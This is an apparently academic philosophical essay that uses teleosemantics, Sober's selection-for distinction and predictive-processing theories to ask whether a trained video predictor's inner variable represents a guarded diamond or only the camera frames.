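Each term belongs to one variable, and ∂L/∂*z*ⱼ is the rate at which the loss would change if only that variable changed. Suppose V controls the pixels that show the pedestal and U controls those that show the wall. If a forecast gets the wall right and the pedestal wrong, ∂L/∂U is zero and ∂L/∂V is not. Any correction to the upstream weights then comes through V.

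The sum also helps to separate functions from side effects. If a weight feeds both variables, with a term of −0.1 for V and −2.3 for U, it rises almost entirely because of U, and the resulting change in V is a by-product, like the thump of a heart. To credit V with a function, we would want evidence that V's own terms contributed much to building and keeping the weights that produce it. The final gradient can't show this, because it is close to zero on average once training has settled. The evidence is in the record of the whole training run, which engineers could in principle save but which no biologist has for the frog.

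A part's job can also differ from the whole system's. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that trains a loan program on the bank's overall financial health. They compare interpreting its approvals as "this loan will improve the bank's health" to a human adviser giving only that answer when asked what he looks for in an application. We would think he was holding something back, since he must be looking for some other property because it tends to help the bank. Similarly, every useful variable in a predictor lowers the loss, so saying that V does so doesn't distinguish it from the others.

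A harder form of the objection concerns which quantities to count as variables. Suppose V is high for diamonds and for open doors, U is high only for open doors, and the decoder draws a diamond in proportion to V − U. The network still predicts frames with open doors correctly, so nothing in training pushes V to stop responding to doors. V alone looks like a sign of a diamond or an open door, but V − U looks like a sign of a diamond. That difference is as real a quantity inside the network as V, and it has its own gradient, as does every other direction in activation space.

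The gradient is therefore evidence against the claim that only the whole network can have a function, but it doesn't settle which of the network's many quantities are signs. On Millikan's theory, signs are what consumers use, so whether V and U are signs depends partly on what happens to them downstream.

### Who uses the variable

At least four things might count as V's consumer in the vault: the decoder, the computation of the loss, the planner, and the owner who watches the forecast. In Millikan's theory, producers and consumers are adapted to work with each other, so the test is whether V and the candidate helped to shape each other.

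| Candidate | What it takes in | Present after training? | History of mutual adaptation with V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder | V itself, with other inner variables | Yes | Yes, throughout training |
| Loss computation | Predicted and recorded frames | No | It shaped V, but V never shaped it |
| Planner | Predicted frames and their ratings | Yes | None, if engineers add it after training |
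| Owner | Predicted frames | Yes | None |

The decoder passes easily. In the one-pixel example, the correction to the decoder's own weight is

∂L/∂*a* = (∂L/∂*p*) · V

which comes to −1.2 times 0.5, or −0.6, and moves *a* from 2 to 2.06. This correction contains V, while the correction to the upstream weight contains *a*. If V had been zero in every episode, *a* would never have moved on account of the prediction error. If *a* had been zero, *w* would not have moved. Each side changed in response to what the other was doing, much as the beavers' slapping and diving must have done.

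Although everything in training depends on the computation of the loss, it isn't a consumer of V, because it never receives V. It receives two frames and returns a number by a formula that training doesn't alter, and the engineers switch it off when training ends. Hunger played a similar role in the frog's history. It helped determine which prey-catching systems lasted, but it used no signal from the eye.

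If the vault's engineers trained the predictor on recorded video and connected the planner afterwards, the planner benefits from V but had no part in V's history, because no plan's success or failure ever affected it. Training the two together would change this, and would also change the training signal.

Human vision has a very long history of selection, but V played no part in it. An owner who learns to read V directly from the activations would be using V, perhaps well, but wouldn't be a consumer in Millikan's sense. A trapper can find beavers by listening for their tail slaps, but a slap still means danger, because what slaps have done for trappers doesn't explain why beavers slap. In the same way, the owner's need to know about the diamond can't by itself make V represent the diamond.

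This leaves the decoder, which has no clear boundary in a real network because each layer uses the results of earlier layers and produces results for later ones. The philosopher Fintan Mallory proposes a helpful condition in *Representation in LLMs*. A relation between two inner states represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network exploits the relation between the states. Mallory's example is the distance between the vectors that stand for two words. The attention heads of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, compare such vectors directly, so the rest of the network can use the information in their relations. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, compress their earlier input into one running vector and have no operation that makes this comparison.

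The condition favours treating V − U as a sign in the predictor if some later layer subtracts U from V, and excludes it if later layers use V and U only for separate purposes. It also excludes any direction that a probe finds by chance and no later layer uses. The condition may not always pick out a single sign, because a layer that subtracts U from V uses V, U and their difference.

### Word embeddings as a precedent

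Philosophers have already applied Millikan's theory to word2vec, a network trained only to predict. Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. When Umeå University announced an early talk by Mallory on the subject, it described word2vec as a relatively straightforward case, with no attention heads and no later fine-tuning.

In one version, the network receives a word and has to predict the words that appear near it. Its first layer turns the word *w* into a vector **v**, the word's embedding. Its output layer holds another vector **u** for each possible neighbour and computes the probability of a neighbour *c* as

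P(*c* | *w*) = exp(**u**_c · **v**_w) / Σ exp(**u**_k · **v**_w)

where the sum runs over every word *k* in the vocabulary. The loss is −log P(*c* | *w*) for the neighbour that actually occurs. Each gradient step moves **v** towards the output vector of that neighbour and away from the average of all the output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The vector stops moving, on average, when its predictions match the text as closely as the network allows. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) notes the result that makes embeddings useful: words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

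The network's parts fit Millikan's scheme well. The first layer is the natural producer, and the output layer, which turns an embedding into probabilities for neighbouring words, is the natural consumer. An embedding helped the output layer in the past because its word tended to occur near the words that the embedding made probable.

Mallory concludes in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, like a hen's call to its chicks, and that their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. The directive side shows in the formula, where the embedding of "queen" makes the output layer raise the probability of "her" and lower that of most other words.

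Such an embedding can be correct about text but useless as a guide to the world. Suppose the training text repeatedly says that persimmons cure mumps. The embedding of "persimmon" will then make "mumps" a likely neighbour. If Mallory is right, that embedding is accurate because the two words do occur together, whether or not persimmons cure mumps. It would be inaccurate if it made "mumps" likely when the two words rarely occurred together in the text.

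Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, in which changes to a sign correspond to changes in what it represents, as with the angle of a bee's dance. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the best-known example, in which subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". If embeddings describe contexts, this shared difference corresponds to a change in the surrounding words, perhaps from "he" and "his" to "she" and "her". We can explain why the difference helps the output layer without any claim about actual men and women.

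The precedent supports applying Millikan's theory to trained networks, and its conclusion that the embeddings describe text favours the proximal side. That conclusion may not carry over to V unchanged. Mallory distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, and V is more like a feature, since many different network states have it to different degrees. Word2vec also has nothing between the embedding and the output layer, whereas a video predictor may compute many things before it outputs any pixels.

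### Whether the theory assumes what it should explain

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the leading theories of mind cannot explain how a physical system that represents nothing first comes to represent something. Wu accepts that one can describe natural selection without mentioning representation, but objects to the role teleosemantics gives to consumers. According to teleosemantics, a state has a content only if some downstream mechanism uses it in the right way, and Wu thinks that a system with this kind of downstream use is already organised as a user of representations. The theory can explain why a state in such a system means one thing and not another, which according to Wu is all that Millikan set out to explain, but it can't explain how the system came to be organised that way.

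Wu gives hidden activations in neural networks as examples of "statistical encoding", which compresses regularities in data and can arise without any earlier representations. Wu's notion of representation is more demanding. The state must be directed at some target, later operations must be sensitive to what the state is about, and a mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer.

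A predictor is a good place to test the charge of circularity because we can follow its whole development step by step. Before training, the weights are random. The decoder multiplies V by an arbitrary number and adds the result to a pixel, and nobody would call this reading a sign. Gradient descent then changes the weights on both sides according to the formulas above, which contain numbers and derivatives but no reference to content. By the end, the decoder depends on V because depending on V has reduced the error. If that is all "use" means in Millikan's theory, the theory doesn't presuppose a user of representations.

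Wu could answer that such a decoder responds only to the size of a number, not to what the number is about. But the frog's prey-catching system, too, responds only to nerve impulses. If sensitivity to content requires more than a response that exists because of its past results, the frog's visual state may fail the test along with V, and Millikan's theory is about something simpler than what Wu wants to explain.

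The requirement about failure is harder for a predictor to meet. During training, a mismatch between the forecast and the recorded frame changes the weights, so errors affect the larger system. Once the engineers freeze the weights, a bad forecast no longer changes them. The network still receives the next recorded frame as input, and if it revised its later forecasts in response, it would arguably be detecting its own error. Otherwise, V has at most the modest kind of content that Millikan assigns to beavers' tail slaps and to magnetosomes. A tail slap can be false even if the beaver never finds out, so we can still reasonably ask whether V is about the frame or the diamond.

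## The argument that the predictor represents only frames

If the decoder is the mechanism that uses V, Millikan's theory seems to give V a content that has nothing to do with diamonds. The argument has four premises:

1. A variable's content is whatever had to hold for its consumer to succeed, on the past occasions that explain why the variable and the consumer are there.
2. V's consumer is the decoder.
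3. The decoder succeeds when the predicted frame matches the recorded one.
4. Given the two frames, the diamond makes no difference to the loss.

It seems to follow that V's content is a fact about frames, such as "the frame will show a diamond".

Even if V represents only frames, it could still be wrong. Suppose V is high and then a robber unexpectedly gets past the locks. The camera records a bare pedestal, so V was false whether it represents the diamond or only the frames. But if V was high because the predictor predicted a faked image of the diamond, V was correct on the frames-only reading.

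### The premises

The first premise is Millikan's theory, and somebody who prefers a producer-based theory can reject it at once.

The reason to accept the second premise is that the decoder is the only candidate that both receives V and developed along with it. But the decoder has many layers, and the layer that receives V may not produce any pixels. It might compute where the diamond's shadow will fall and pass the result to later layers. A defender of the argument can reply that the layer came to compute this only because doing so improved the predicted frame. Every update to the layer's weights was calculated starting from ∂L/∂*p*, the rate at which the loss changes with the predicted frame.

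Premise 3 distinguishes a predictor from a frog, whose prey-catching system lasted because it fed frogs. The decoder's weights lasted because its predicted frames resembled recorded frames. Few predicted frames match the recorded ones exactly, so success comes in degrees, but these are still degrees of resemblance between frames.

The fourth premise is a case of screening off:

P(loss | frame, prediction, diamond) = P(loss | frame, prediction)

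The loss on an episode is *d*(*p*, *f*), the difference between the predicted frame *p* and the recorded frame *f*. Anyone who knows both frames can calculate the loss, and learning what was in the room would not change the result.

The rest of the training procedure doesn't use the diamond either. The program computes each weight change from the earlier frames, the planned actions, the current weights and the recorded frame. Suppose a second vault has never held a diamond, but a display in front of its camera happens to have produced exactly the same recordings. A network trained on those recordings would end up identical to one trained on the first vault's, provided both started with the same weights and received the recordings in the same order. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses a similar case against the idea that language models acquire functions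 involving the world when they learn to predict text. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing would plausibly still predict that language very well.

Cases like these support the argument less than they seem to. Millikan ties content to history, and accepts that an exact double of a person could lack functions that the person has. Two identical networks with different pasts could therefore differ in content. Diamonds may have played a part in producing the network in the first vault, where they were in front of the camera most of the time, even though the second vault shows that a network like it can be produced without them.

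### Ten thousand episodes

A numerical example shows what the loss can and cannot favour. In each of 10,000 training episodes, the network receives some earlier frames and the planned actions, and predicts one frame. In 8,900 episodes, the diamond is present and the camera's view is clear. In 1,000, the diamond is gone and the view is clear. In the other 100, the diamond is gone, but a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of the diamond. Assume that the picture looks exactly like the real diamond, that the earlier frames and planned actions are enough to predict which of the three cases will occur, and that the loss is 1 for a wrong frame and 0 for a right one.

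Three networks differ in what their variables track. The first has a variable that tracks the diamond, and its decoder copies that variable to the output, drawing a diamond whenever it is high. The second does the same with a variable that tracks the frame. The third has separate variables for whether the diamond is there and whether the screen is up, and its decoder draws a diamond if either is high.

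| Episodes | Diamond | Camera | Frame shows a diamond | Network that tracks the diamond | Network that tracks the frame | Network that stores diamond and screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,900 | present | clear | yes | right | right | right |
| 1,000 | gone | clear | no | right | right | right |
| 100 | gone | behind the screen | yes | wrong | right | right |
| Total errors | | | | 100 | 0 | 0 |

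The first network has an average loss of 0.01. If the loss were the squared error and the network's decoder could draw a faint diamond, the network could reduce this slightly by drawing one whenever its variable is low. The frame shows a diamond in 100 of those 1,100 cases, so the best brightness is about 0.09, which lowers the average loss to about 0.0091. To lower it further, the network has to register the screen. Training will therefore tend either to raise the variable in screen episodes, which makes it track frames, or to build a second variable for the screen.

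This first network also shows why the formula for premise 4 has to include the prediction. The network errs in 100 of the 9,000 episodes whose frame shows a diamond, or about 1.1 per cent, and these are exactly the episodes where the diamond isn't real. Given the frame alone, then, the loss depends entirely on whether the diamond is real. But the diamond affects the loss only through the prediction, so it makes no further difference once the prediction is also given.

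The second and third networks both have zero loss in every episode, so once training reaches either one, no prediction error remains to push it towards the other. Which one it reaches must depend on something else, such as the starting weights or which arrangement the architecture makes easier to learn. Requiring the network to predict a second frame can change this, but as long as it predicts only one, even a complete record of its training losses wouldn't show whether it contains a variable that follows the diamond.

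The third network is also a problem for the claim that every variable is about the frame. Its diamond variable is high in 8,900 episodes, while the frame shows a diamond in 9,000. If the variable meant "the frame will show a diamond" when high and the opposite when low, it would be false in the 100 screen episodes, even though the network predicted all of those frames perfectly. A better defence of the claim is that the decoder uses the two variables together and only the pair has a content, much as one digit of a house number doesn't name a house. This is consistent and fits premise 1, because the decoder's success depended on the pair, but it ignores an obvious difference between the two variables that anyone explaining how the network works would want to mention.

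### Selection of and selection for

Suppose we leave out the 100 screen episodes. In the 9,900 that remain, the diamond is present exactly when the frame shows one, and the first two networks behave identically. There are no errors, so we can't use error counts to determine what training favoured.

In 1984, Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait, and many philosophers have used this distinction on problems of this kind. As Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason.

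*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the child's toy that Sober uses to illustrate the distinction. The toy is a cylinder with three levels separated by layers with holes, and the holes in the lower layer are smaller. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. When a child shakes the toy, the red balls end up at the bottom. The toy has selected balls that are small and red, but it has selected them for being small. The test is to imagine balls that have only one of the two properties. A small blue ball would have reached the bottom, and a large red one would not.

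The same test seems to favour frames. The loss would have been just as low if V had matched the frame without matching the diamond, but higher if V had matched the diamond without matching the frame. In the screen episodes, the loss did go up for the network that tracked the diamond. On this evidence, there was selection for matching the frame, and only selection of matching the diamond.

Fodor doubted that nature contains facts about what selection is for, because such facts would require either an agent who chooses or laws about which traits are fitter. Sober answers that they require only causal facts of the kind biologists establish, such as that DDT resistance helped a pest survive. Even Fodor concedes that the toy sorts for shape or size because of how its mechanism works. What training selects for likewise depends on its mechanism, which is a formula that engineers wrote to compare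 frames.

The test has a limitation, though. It works well for properties that merely occur together, such as a ball's size and colour. In the vault case, suppose a guard in another room writes "secure" in a ledger whenever the diamond is on its pedestal. In the clear episodes, the ledger entry always accompanies the diamond's image but has no effect on what the camera records. Sober's distinction gives a good reason to deny that V is about the ledger.

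The diamond, unlike the ledger entry, is part of the causal chain that produces the frame, because light from it enters the lens and makes the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such chains as a separate problem and illustrates them with an example of Neander's. A gene in antelopes changes the shape of their haemoglobin, which raises their oxygen uptake. This lets them live on higher ground, where the richer summer pasture leaves them better nourished. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread, so there was selection for all of them.

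The imaginary test gives a bad answer when we apply it to two links in that chain. A gene that got antelopes to the rich pasture without raising their oxygen uptake would have spread anyway, and one that raised their oxygen uptake without getting them there might not have. We would have to conclude that there was no selection for oxygen uptake, although that is how the antelopes got to the pasture. Similarly, matching the diamond may be how V matched the frame in the 8,900 episodes where a diamond was in front of the camera. The comparison is imperfect because the gene causes every later step in its chain, whereas V causes neither the diamond nor the recorded frame. But the cases are similar enough to show that selection for matching the frame doesn't exclude selection for matching the diamond.

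Philosophers have applied the same argument to the frog and reached the opposite conclusion, that its state represents the distal item, the fly. Artiga reports that, according to defenders of teleosemantics, the frog's detector would not have evolved if small dark things had not come with flies, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. The argument gives a proximal answer for the predictor because the predictor's benefit came from the frame, whereas the frog's came from the fly.

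Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, object that this argument proves too much. If flies had not helped frogs to survive and reproduce, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did help instead. By the same reasoning, the frog's state should mean "something good for fitness here". Artiga adds that every other representation in nature would then mean this too. The same problem arises for the vault. If the engineers had written a loss that compared predictions with something other than frames, training would not have kept V for matching frames. A defender who uses the test to favor frames over diamonds therefore has to explain why it doesn't also favor "something that lowers the loss" over frames.

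Goode and Griffiths conclude that the test applies only to properties at the same level of explanation, and that the remaining indeterminacy is harmless because different branches of biology can use different contents. Artiga accepts the restriction but denies that the properties in dispute are at different levels. A coat can be warm without being good for fitness, so the two properties are not related as red is to coloured. Artiga also denies that the indeterminacy is harmless, because if content varies with the biologist's interests, the theory no longer explains how representation arises in nature. Artiga nevertheless agrees that using the test to fix content goes beyond what Sober's analysis supports, so the practice needs its own defence. The indeterminacy would also be a problem for the owner of the vault, who needs to know whether a high V in an empty room is an error.

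### What training optimized the variable to reflect

Some writers on AI have reached teleosemantics by thinking about optimization. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski plays down the biology and defines the meaning of something as what it has been optimized to reflect. Demski gives the example of a language model optimized by gradient descent. Applied to V, the definition most naturally implies that V represents frames, because each correction made the predicted frame more like the recorded one.

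Demski also traces the optimization further back, from the model to gradient descent, then to the people who developed it, and then to evolution. In the setup so far, the engineers' wish to protect a diamond could affect V only through their choice of recordings and of a loss, and the loss they chose compares frames. This weakens the argument that V inherits a purpose from the engineers because its optimization traces back to people.

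The definition has two readings, which give different answers for the third network. Demski calls them historical optimization, which requires that something in the past did the optimizing, and structural optimization, which requires only that the hypothesis that the thing has a purpose predicts its features well. Demski regards the choice between them as open. The third network's diamond variable agrees with the diamond in all 10,000 episodes and with the frame in only 9,900, so on the structural reading "it is optimized to reflect the diamond" looks like the better hypothesis. The argument for frames relies on Millikan's theory being historical.

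A remark by the philosopher Steve Petersen about language models fits the historical reading. When a model writes that the earth is flat, we can call this an error by our standards, but Petersen suggests that a model that predicts the next tokens (words and pieces of words) well does not seem to be misrepresenting anything by its own standards. He offers this tentatively and admits to some confusion about how the philosophical problem carries over to neural networks. If he is right, a predictor that correctly forecasts a fake image of a diamond does not seem to be misrepresenting anything by its own standards either, because it did what training shaped it to do, even though the owner has been misled.

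Several philosophers have developed the argument about text more fully. According to Grindrod, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting missing words is an "intralinguistic" task, about how probable words are given other words, and so cannot supply the functions that a teleosemantic theory needs. Butlin has since modified this view, but Grindrod endorses the original point for models trained only to predict missing words. Mallory similarly concludes that word embeddings describe the contexts of words.

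Grindrod does not infer that such models are sensitive only to the surface of text. The language model BERT, for example, encodes grammatical categories and which expressions refer to the same thing, although nobody labelled these in its training data. So one can accept that a network encodes a hidden fact and still deny that it has the function of representing that fact. Someone who holds that V represents only frames can therefore admit that V carries a great deal of information about the diamond, but deny that V has the function of representing the diamond.

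In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) gives the related warning that a network's states may mirror one structure in the world only because they mirror a second, nearer structure that mirrors the first, and the nearer one may be what explains the network's behaviour. If a researcher found that V rises and falls with the diamond, this might be only a by-product of V's agreement with the frame. Williams still thinks that even the states of a model trained on text could have contents about the world, if the model exploits its correspondence with the world in a way that explains its success at a task.

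The published case most like the vault comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière, who imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. Engineers fit millions of people with it at birth and train a network on the recordings. The network compresses each stretch of experience, perhaps five seconds long, into a vector and learns to predict the next stretch from the earlier ones. A decoder turns vectors back into recordings. The network's states would link the sight of a coconut with its feel and with the sound of the word "coconut". Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this is enough to make those states refer to coconuts, because the network has access only to recordings of people's interactions with the world. They do not conclude that the states are about the recordings.

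The camera frames in the example above are better evidence of what is nearby than text usually is, which seems to favour the view that V represents the diamond. Williams points out that people constantly use words for things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is weak evidence of a coconut nearby. But a real diamond was in the room for 8,900 of the 9,000 frames that show one. This difference doesn't affect the argument that V represents only frames, because its premises concern what the decoder needed, not how much information V carries.

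### The weakest step

Premises 3 and 4 are hard to dispute given the loss. The weakest premise is an unlisted assumption the argument also relies on, that if success is a matching frame, then the conditions for success concern only frames.

Premise 3 states what counts as success, but premise 1 concerns the conditions that explain how the decoder achieved it, which may be different. An archer succeeds by hitting the target, but an explanation of how she does it may have to mention the wind. Similarly, the decoder has to produce its picture before the camera records the real one, and the explanation of why the two so often match might include facts about the room.

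Premise 4 can't close this gap, because it takes the predicted frame as given and doesn't address how the network came to predict it. The premise is also true of every network trained with this loss, including the third one, which tracks the diamond and the screen separately. If premise 4 were enough to show that a network's variables were about frames, we would know this without looking inside any network.

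Defenders of frames can still argue for the missing premise. On Artiga's statement of Millikan's rule, content comes from the least detailed Normal explanation, and a very short one is that the decoder's picture matched because V was high and the frame was going to show a diamond. This explanation doesn't mention the room. For the network that tracks the frame, it also covers all 9,000 episodes in which V was high and the picture matched, whereas an explanation that cites the diamond covers only 8,900 and needs a supplement for the screen. Anyone who thinks that V is about the diamond has to show that the short explanation leaves out something that a Normal explanation must include.

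## The reply that good predictions are explained by tracking the diamond

Millikan takes a sign's content from the condition that explains the success of whatever uses the sign, and this condition is usually different from the success itself. For example, a frog's prey-catching system succeeds when the frog gets a meal. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means that there is food in a certain place, not that the frog is getting a meal, because food in that place explains why past strikes produced meals.

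People who think V represents the diamond can therefore accept all four premises of the argument for frames and still reject its conclusion. They agree that the decoder succeeds when its predicted frame matches the recorded one. But they add that we have to explain why it succeeded so often, and that the explanation depends on what was in the room. The decoder drew a diamond because V was high, and the recorded frame showed one because a diamond was on the pedestal in front of a working camera. So the two frames matched because V corresponded to the diamond.

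A shorter rival explanation is that the frames matched because V was high and the camera was going to record a diamond. A defender of the diamond explanation can object that this repeats half of what it should explain, since once the decoder has drawn a diamond, a match consists in the recorded frame showing one too. If someone calls heads and wins one coin toss, it may be enough to explain that the coin landed heads. But if she wins 99 tosses out of 100, we want to know what connects her calls with the coin. A Normal explanation covers a whole history of successes, so it should identify what connected V with the later frames, which in 8,900 of the 10,000 episodes was the diamond.

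The frame theorist, who holds that V represents only frames, has a good answer to this in Millikan's treatment of the frog. The image on the frog's retina connects the frog's signal with the fly but isn't part of the content, because the frog can strike and get a meal without it. The same test applies to the decoder. If thieves unexpectedly take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, V is high only by mistake, but the decoder's prediction still matches the frame. If the diamond is safe and a moth settles on the lens, the decoder fails. So the decoder's success on a single frame depends on the frame itself, and the diamond explains only why the producer usually supplies a high V at the right times.

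The reply is stronger when the decoder has to predict more than one frame correctly. In the case of the thieves, the decoder predicts correctly by luck, and only for as long as the picture stays up.

### A second frame

Suppose the network must also predict a second frame in each of the same 10,000 episodes, which the camera records after any screen has come down. Nobody moves the diamond between the two frames, and each wrong frame still adds 1 to the loss.

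| Episodes | Diamond | First frame | Second frame | Errors if the network stores only the first frame | Errors if it stores only the diamond | Errors if it stores diamond and screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,900 | present | diamond | diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | gone | bare pedestal | bare pedestal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | gone, screen up | diamond | bare pedestal | 100 | 100 | 0 |

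A network that stores only what the first frame will show must draw both frames from that one variable, so in the screen episodes it draws a diamond twice and is wrong the second time. Drawing the second diamond fainter hardly helps. If the loss were the squared error, the best brightness would be about 0.989, and the total error would fall only from 100 to about 98.9. A network that stores only the diamond does equally badly, because it gets the first frame wrong in the same 100 episodes.

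With only one frame to predict, a network could reach zero loss without any variable that tracked the diamond. With two, a network gets a lower loss if it distinguishes a real diamond from a picture of one. Someone who thinks the network represents the diamond can say that the network with two variables predicts both frames correctly because one variable corresponds to the diamond and the other to the screen.

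The frame theorist can answer that "diamond present" and "the second frame will show a diamond" are true in the same 8,900 episodes and false in the other 1,100. The screen variable translates equally well as "the two frames will differ". So the network could just as well be storing facts about the two frames as facts about the diamond and the screen, since its activations are the same under either pair of labels.

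The second frame even removes a difficulty for the frame theorist. When there was only one frame, in 100 episodes the diamond variable did not match it, and the theorist's best defence was that only the two variables together had content. Now each variable can have its own content, and neither content is about the room.

### A screen that may come down at any time

That translation works because the second frame always comes after the screen has gone. Suppose instead that the camera keeps recording and that, before each new frame, the screen has a one-in-ten chance of coming down. No network can predict when the screen will come down, but a network that stores the diamond separately from the screen can predict what the camera will show once it does.

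No particular frame can now substitute for the diamond. Of the 100 episodes that begin with a screen, the screen is still up in about 35 after ten chances to fall, in about 12 after twenty and in about one after 44. If V meant "the tenth new frame will show a diamond", it would be false in about 35 episodes when it was low, even though it was tracking the room perfectly.

The frame theorist could propose the content "the frames will eventually settle on showing a diamond". This works as long as nobody puts the screen back or steals the diamond later. If either can happen, the content has to become the conditional "if the camera had a clear view now, its frame would show a diamond". That can be true even if the view stays blocked until the recording ends. A clear view also requires that the lights are on, the lens is clean and the camera points at the pedestal, and this list has no obvious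 end.

Phenomenalists tried something similar with human experience. They held that talk about physical objects is really talk about actual and possible experiences. John Stuart Mill, the best-known early phenomenalist, described matter in 1865 as a "permanent possibility of sensation". On this view, "there is a table in the next room" means roughly that anyone who went in and looked would have certain visual experiences. The frame theorist's conditional has the same form, with camera frames in place of experiences.

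In 1948, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued against phenomenalism that no statement about experience follows from "there is a table in the next room" alone, because what a visitor would see also depends on the lighting and the visitor's eyes. We can add that the light is good and the eyes are healthy, but then we are talking about physical things again. Similarly, in the vault, "clear view" means that nothing stands between the pedestal and the lens. The frame theorist can't replace this with a description of the current frame, because the picture on the screen looks exactly like the diamond.

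A predictor takes in planned actions as commands to the vault's machinery, which gives a frame theorist a resource that phenomenalists lacked. The theorist could say that the inner variables together represent a table that lists the frames that would follow each sequence of commands. This table doesn't mention screens or diamonds. With ten possible commands at each of twenty steps, it would have 10²⁰ entries. It also gives a content only to all the variables together. A command to swing an arm aside may uncover the pedestal or cover it, depending on where the arm is, so V by itself doesn't determine what the camera would record after any sequence of commands.

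The frame theorist also needn't accept the phenomenalist's most ambitious claim, that diamonds are nothing over and above possible frames. She need only say that V isn't about diamonds. But moving to possible frames weakens her original case. She preferred frames because the loss only compares predicted frames with recorded ones. A frame that the camera would have recorded if someone had removed the screen never entered the loss. It had no more effect on training than the diamond did, and arguably less, since the diamond helped to cause thousands of frames that the camera did record.

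So how good the frame reading is depends on the training data. If the network predicts one frame, or a few at fixed times, a simple fact about frames explains the decoder's success. If it predicts many frames under changing and unpredictable conditions, the simple explanation is that V was high when the diamond was there, and the frame theorist needs an open-ended list of conditionals to say the same thing.

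### Ryder's model-building brain

According to Dan Ryder's SINBAD theory of the brain, pyramidal cells, the most common type of cell in the cerebral cortex, come to respond to hidden causes by learning to predict. Each cell receives signals through several branches, and each branch adjusts until its contribution predicts what the other branches contribute. Suppose one branch receives signals from the sight of fur and another from the sound of purring. They can reliably predict each other's contributions only if both come to respond to whatever makes fur and purring go together, which is a cat.

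Ryder calls such things sources of mutual information. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a conference paper with almost the same title as Demski's essay, he explains why they exist. The properties of water go together because of its chemical structure, those of cats because cats share an evolutionary history, and those of screwdrivers partly because screwdrivers have a purpose. Different cells tend to settle on different sources, and the links between cells come to mirror the regularities among the sources. The result resembles an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. If you know where Earth will be in two months, you can turn the model until its Earth is there and read off the position of Venus.

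In the vault, the diamond's outline, glitter and shadow occur together across many frames because there is a diamond on the pedestal. If a predictor learned as Ryder thinks the cortex does, we should expect one of its variables to come to track the diamond.

According to Ryder, settling on a source is not enough to represent it. He imagines a machine that makes a mould of an object, shrinks the mould and produces a small plastic model. If someone puts in a brown hat, the model represents the shape of that hat, because the hat was the template and the machine was designed to copy shapes. A white model doesn't misrepresent the hat's colour, because the machine wasn't designed to copy colours. *Neurosemantics* (2002), Ryder's dissertation, gives the general rule that a model's content depends on the principles by which its machine was designed and on the machine's history of interaction with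 its environment.

The history half of this rule supports the view that the network represents the diamond. The frame theorist argues that the diamond is irrelevant because training on recordings of a display that never had a diamond behind it could produce an identical network. Ryder would reply that the two networks had different templates. He makes a similar point about a structure in someone's brain that fits elms and beeches equally well. Its origin determines which tree it represents, and nothing determines this in a creature that assembled itself by chance.

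The design half is harder to transfer to a predictor. Ryder argues that evolution designed the cortex to build models of regularities that involve sources such as cats and water. But engineers designed the predictor's training to make it reproduce frames, so the diamond may be to the predictor what the hat's colour is to the plastic model. SINBAD gives a good reason to expect a variable that tracks the diamond, but Ryder's claim that cells in the cortex represent their sources depends on what evolution designed the cortex to do.

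Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, praises Ryder's theory for its explicit mechanism but argues that it doesn't need functions to explain misrepresentation. This argument would help someone who wants to say that V represents the diamond regardless of what training selected V for, but not someone who wants to reach that conclusion from Millikan's theory.

### Predictive brains

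Predictive processing is the theory in cognitive science that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Each level of a hierarchy sends predictions to the level below and receives an error signal when they are wrong. Such a brain seems to be in the same position as the predictor, since it can check its predictions only against its input. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) nevertheless uses Millikan's theory to argue that the brain's predictions represent external states of affairs.

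One of their examples resembles the episodes with a screen. You wake at night and see a sinister figure in the corner, but when you turn on the light, it is a pile of clothes on a chair. In the dark, the hypothesis of a figure predicted your sensory input very well. Pain and Mann still count it as false from the start, because there was no figure. A theorist who thought the brain represents only its input would have to say that the hypothesis was right about the dark room and went wrong only in what it implied about the lit room.

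Their argument treats each level as a sender or receiver of signals. A receiver has the function of bringing about some effect, but the effect also depends on conditions in the world that the receiver can't observe. They argue that if a receiver does better by relying on a signal than without one, only a relation between the signal and those conditions can explain this. They illustrate this with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Its predictions help it press the lever, so the relation that matters is between the predictions and the lever.

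The rat's case is convincing mostly because food reinforced the rat's behaviour, and predicting the sensations of a lever would not have fed it. That reason doesn't apply to the vault's predictor, which is rewarded only when its predicted frame matches the camera's.

Pain and Mann also give an argument that doesn't depend on food. They say a level's function is, at minimum, to reduce prediction error over the long term. Following the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, they hold that reducing this error also increases the mutual information between the brain's models and the world. They conclude that this function is "extensionally equivalent" to the function of representing the world accurately, meaning the two descriptions apply to exactly the same cases.

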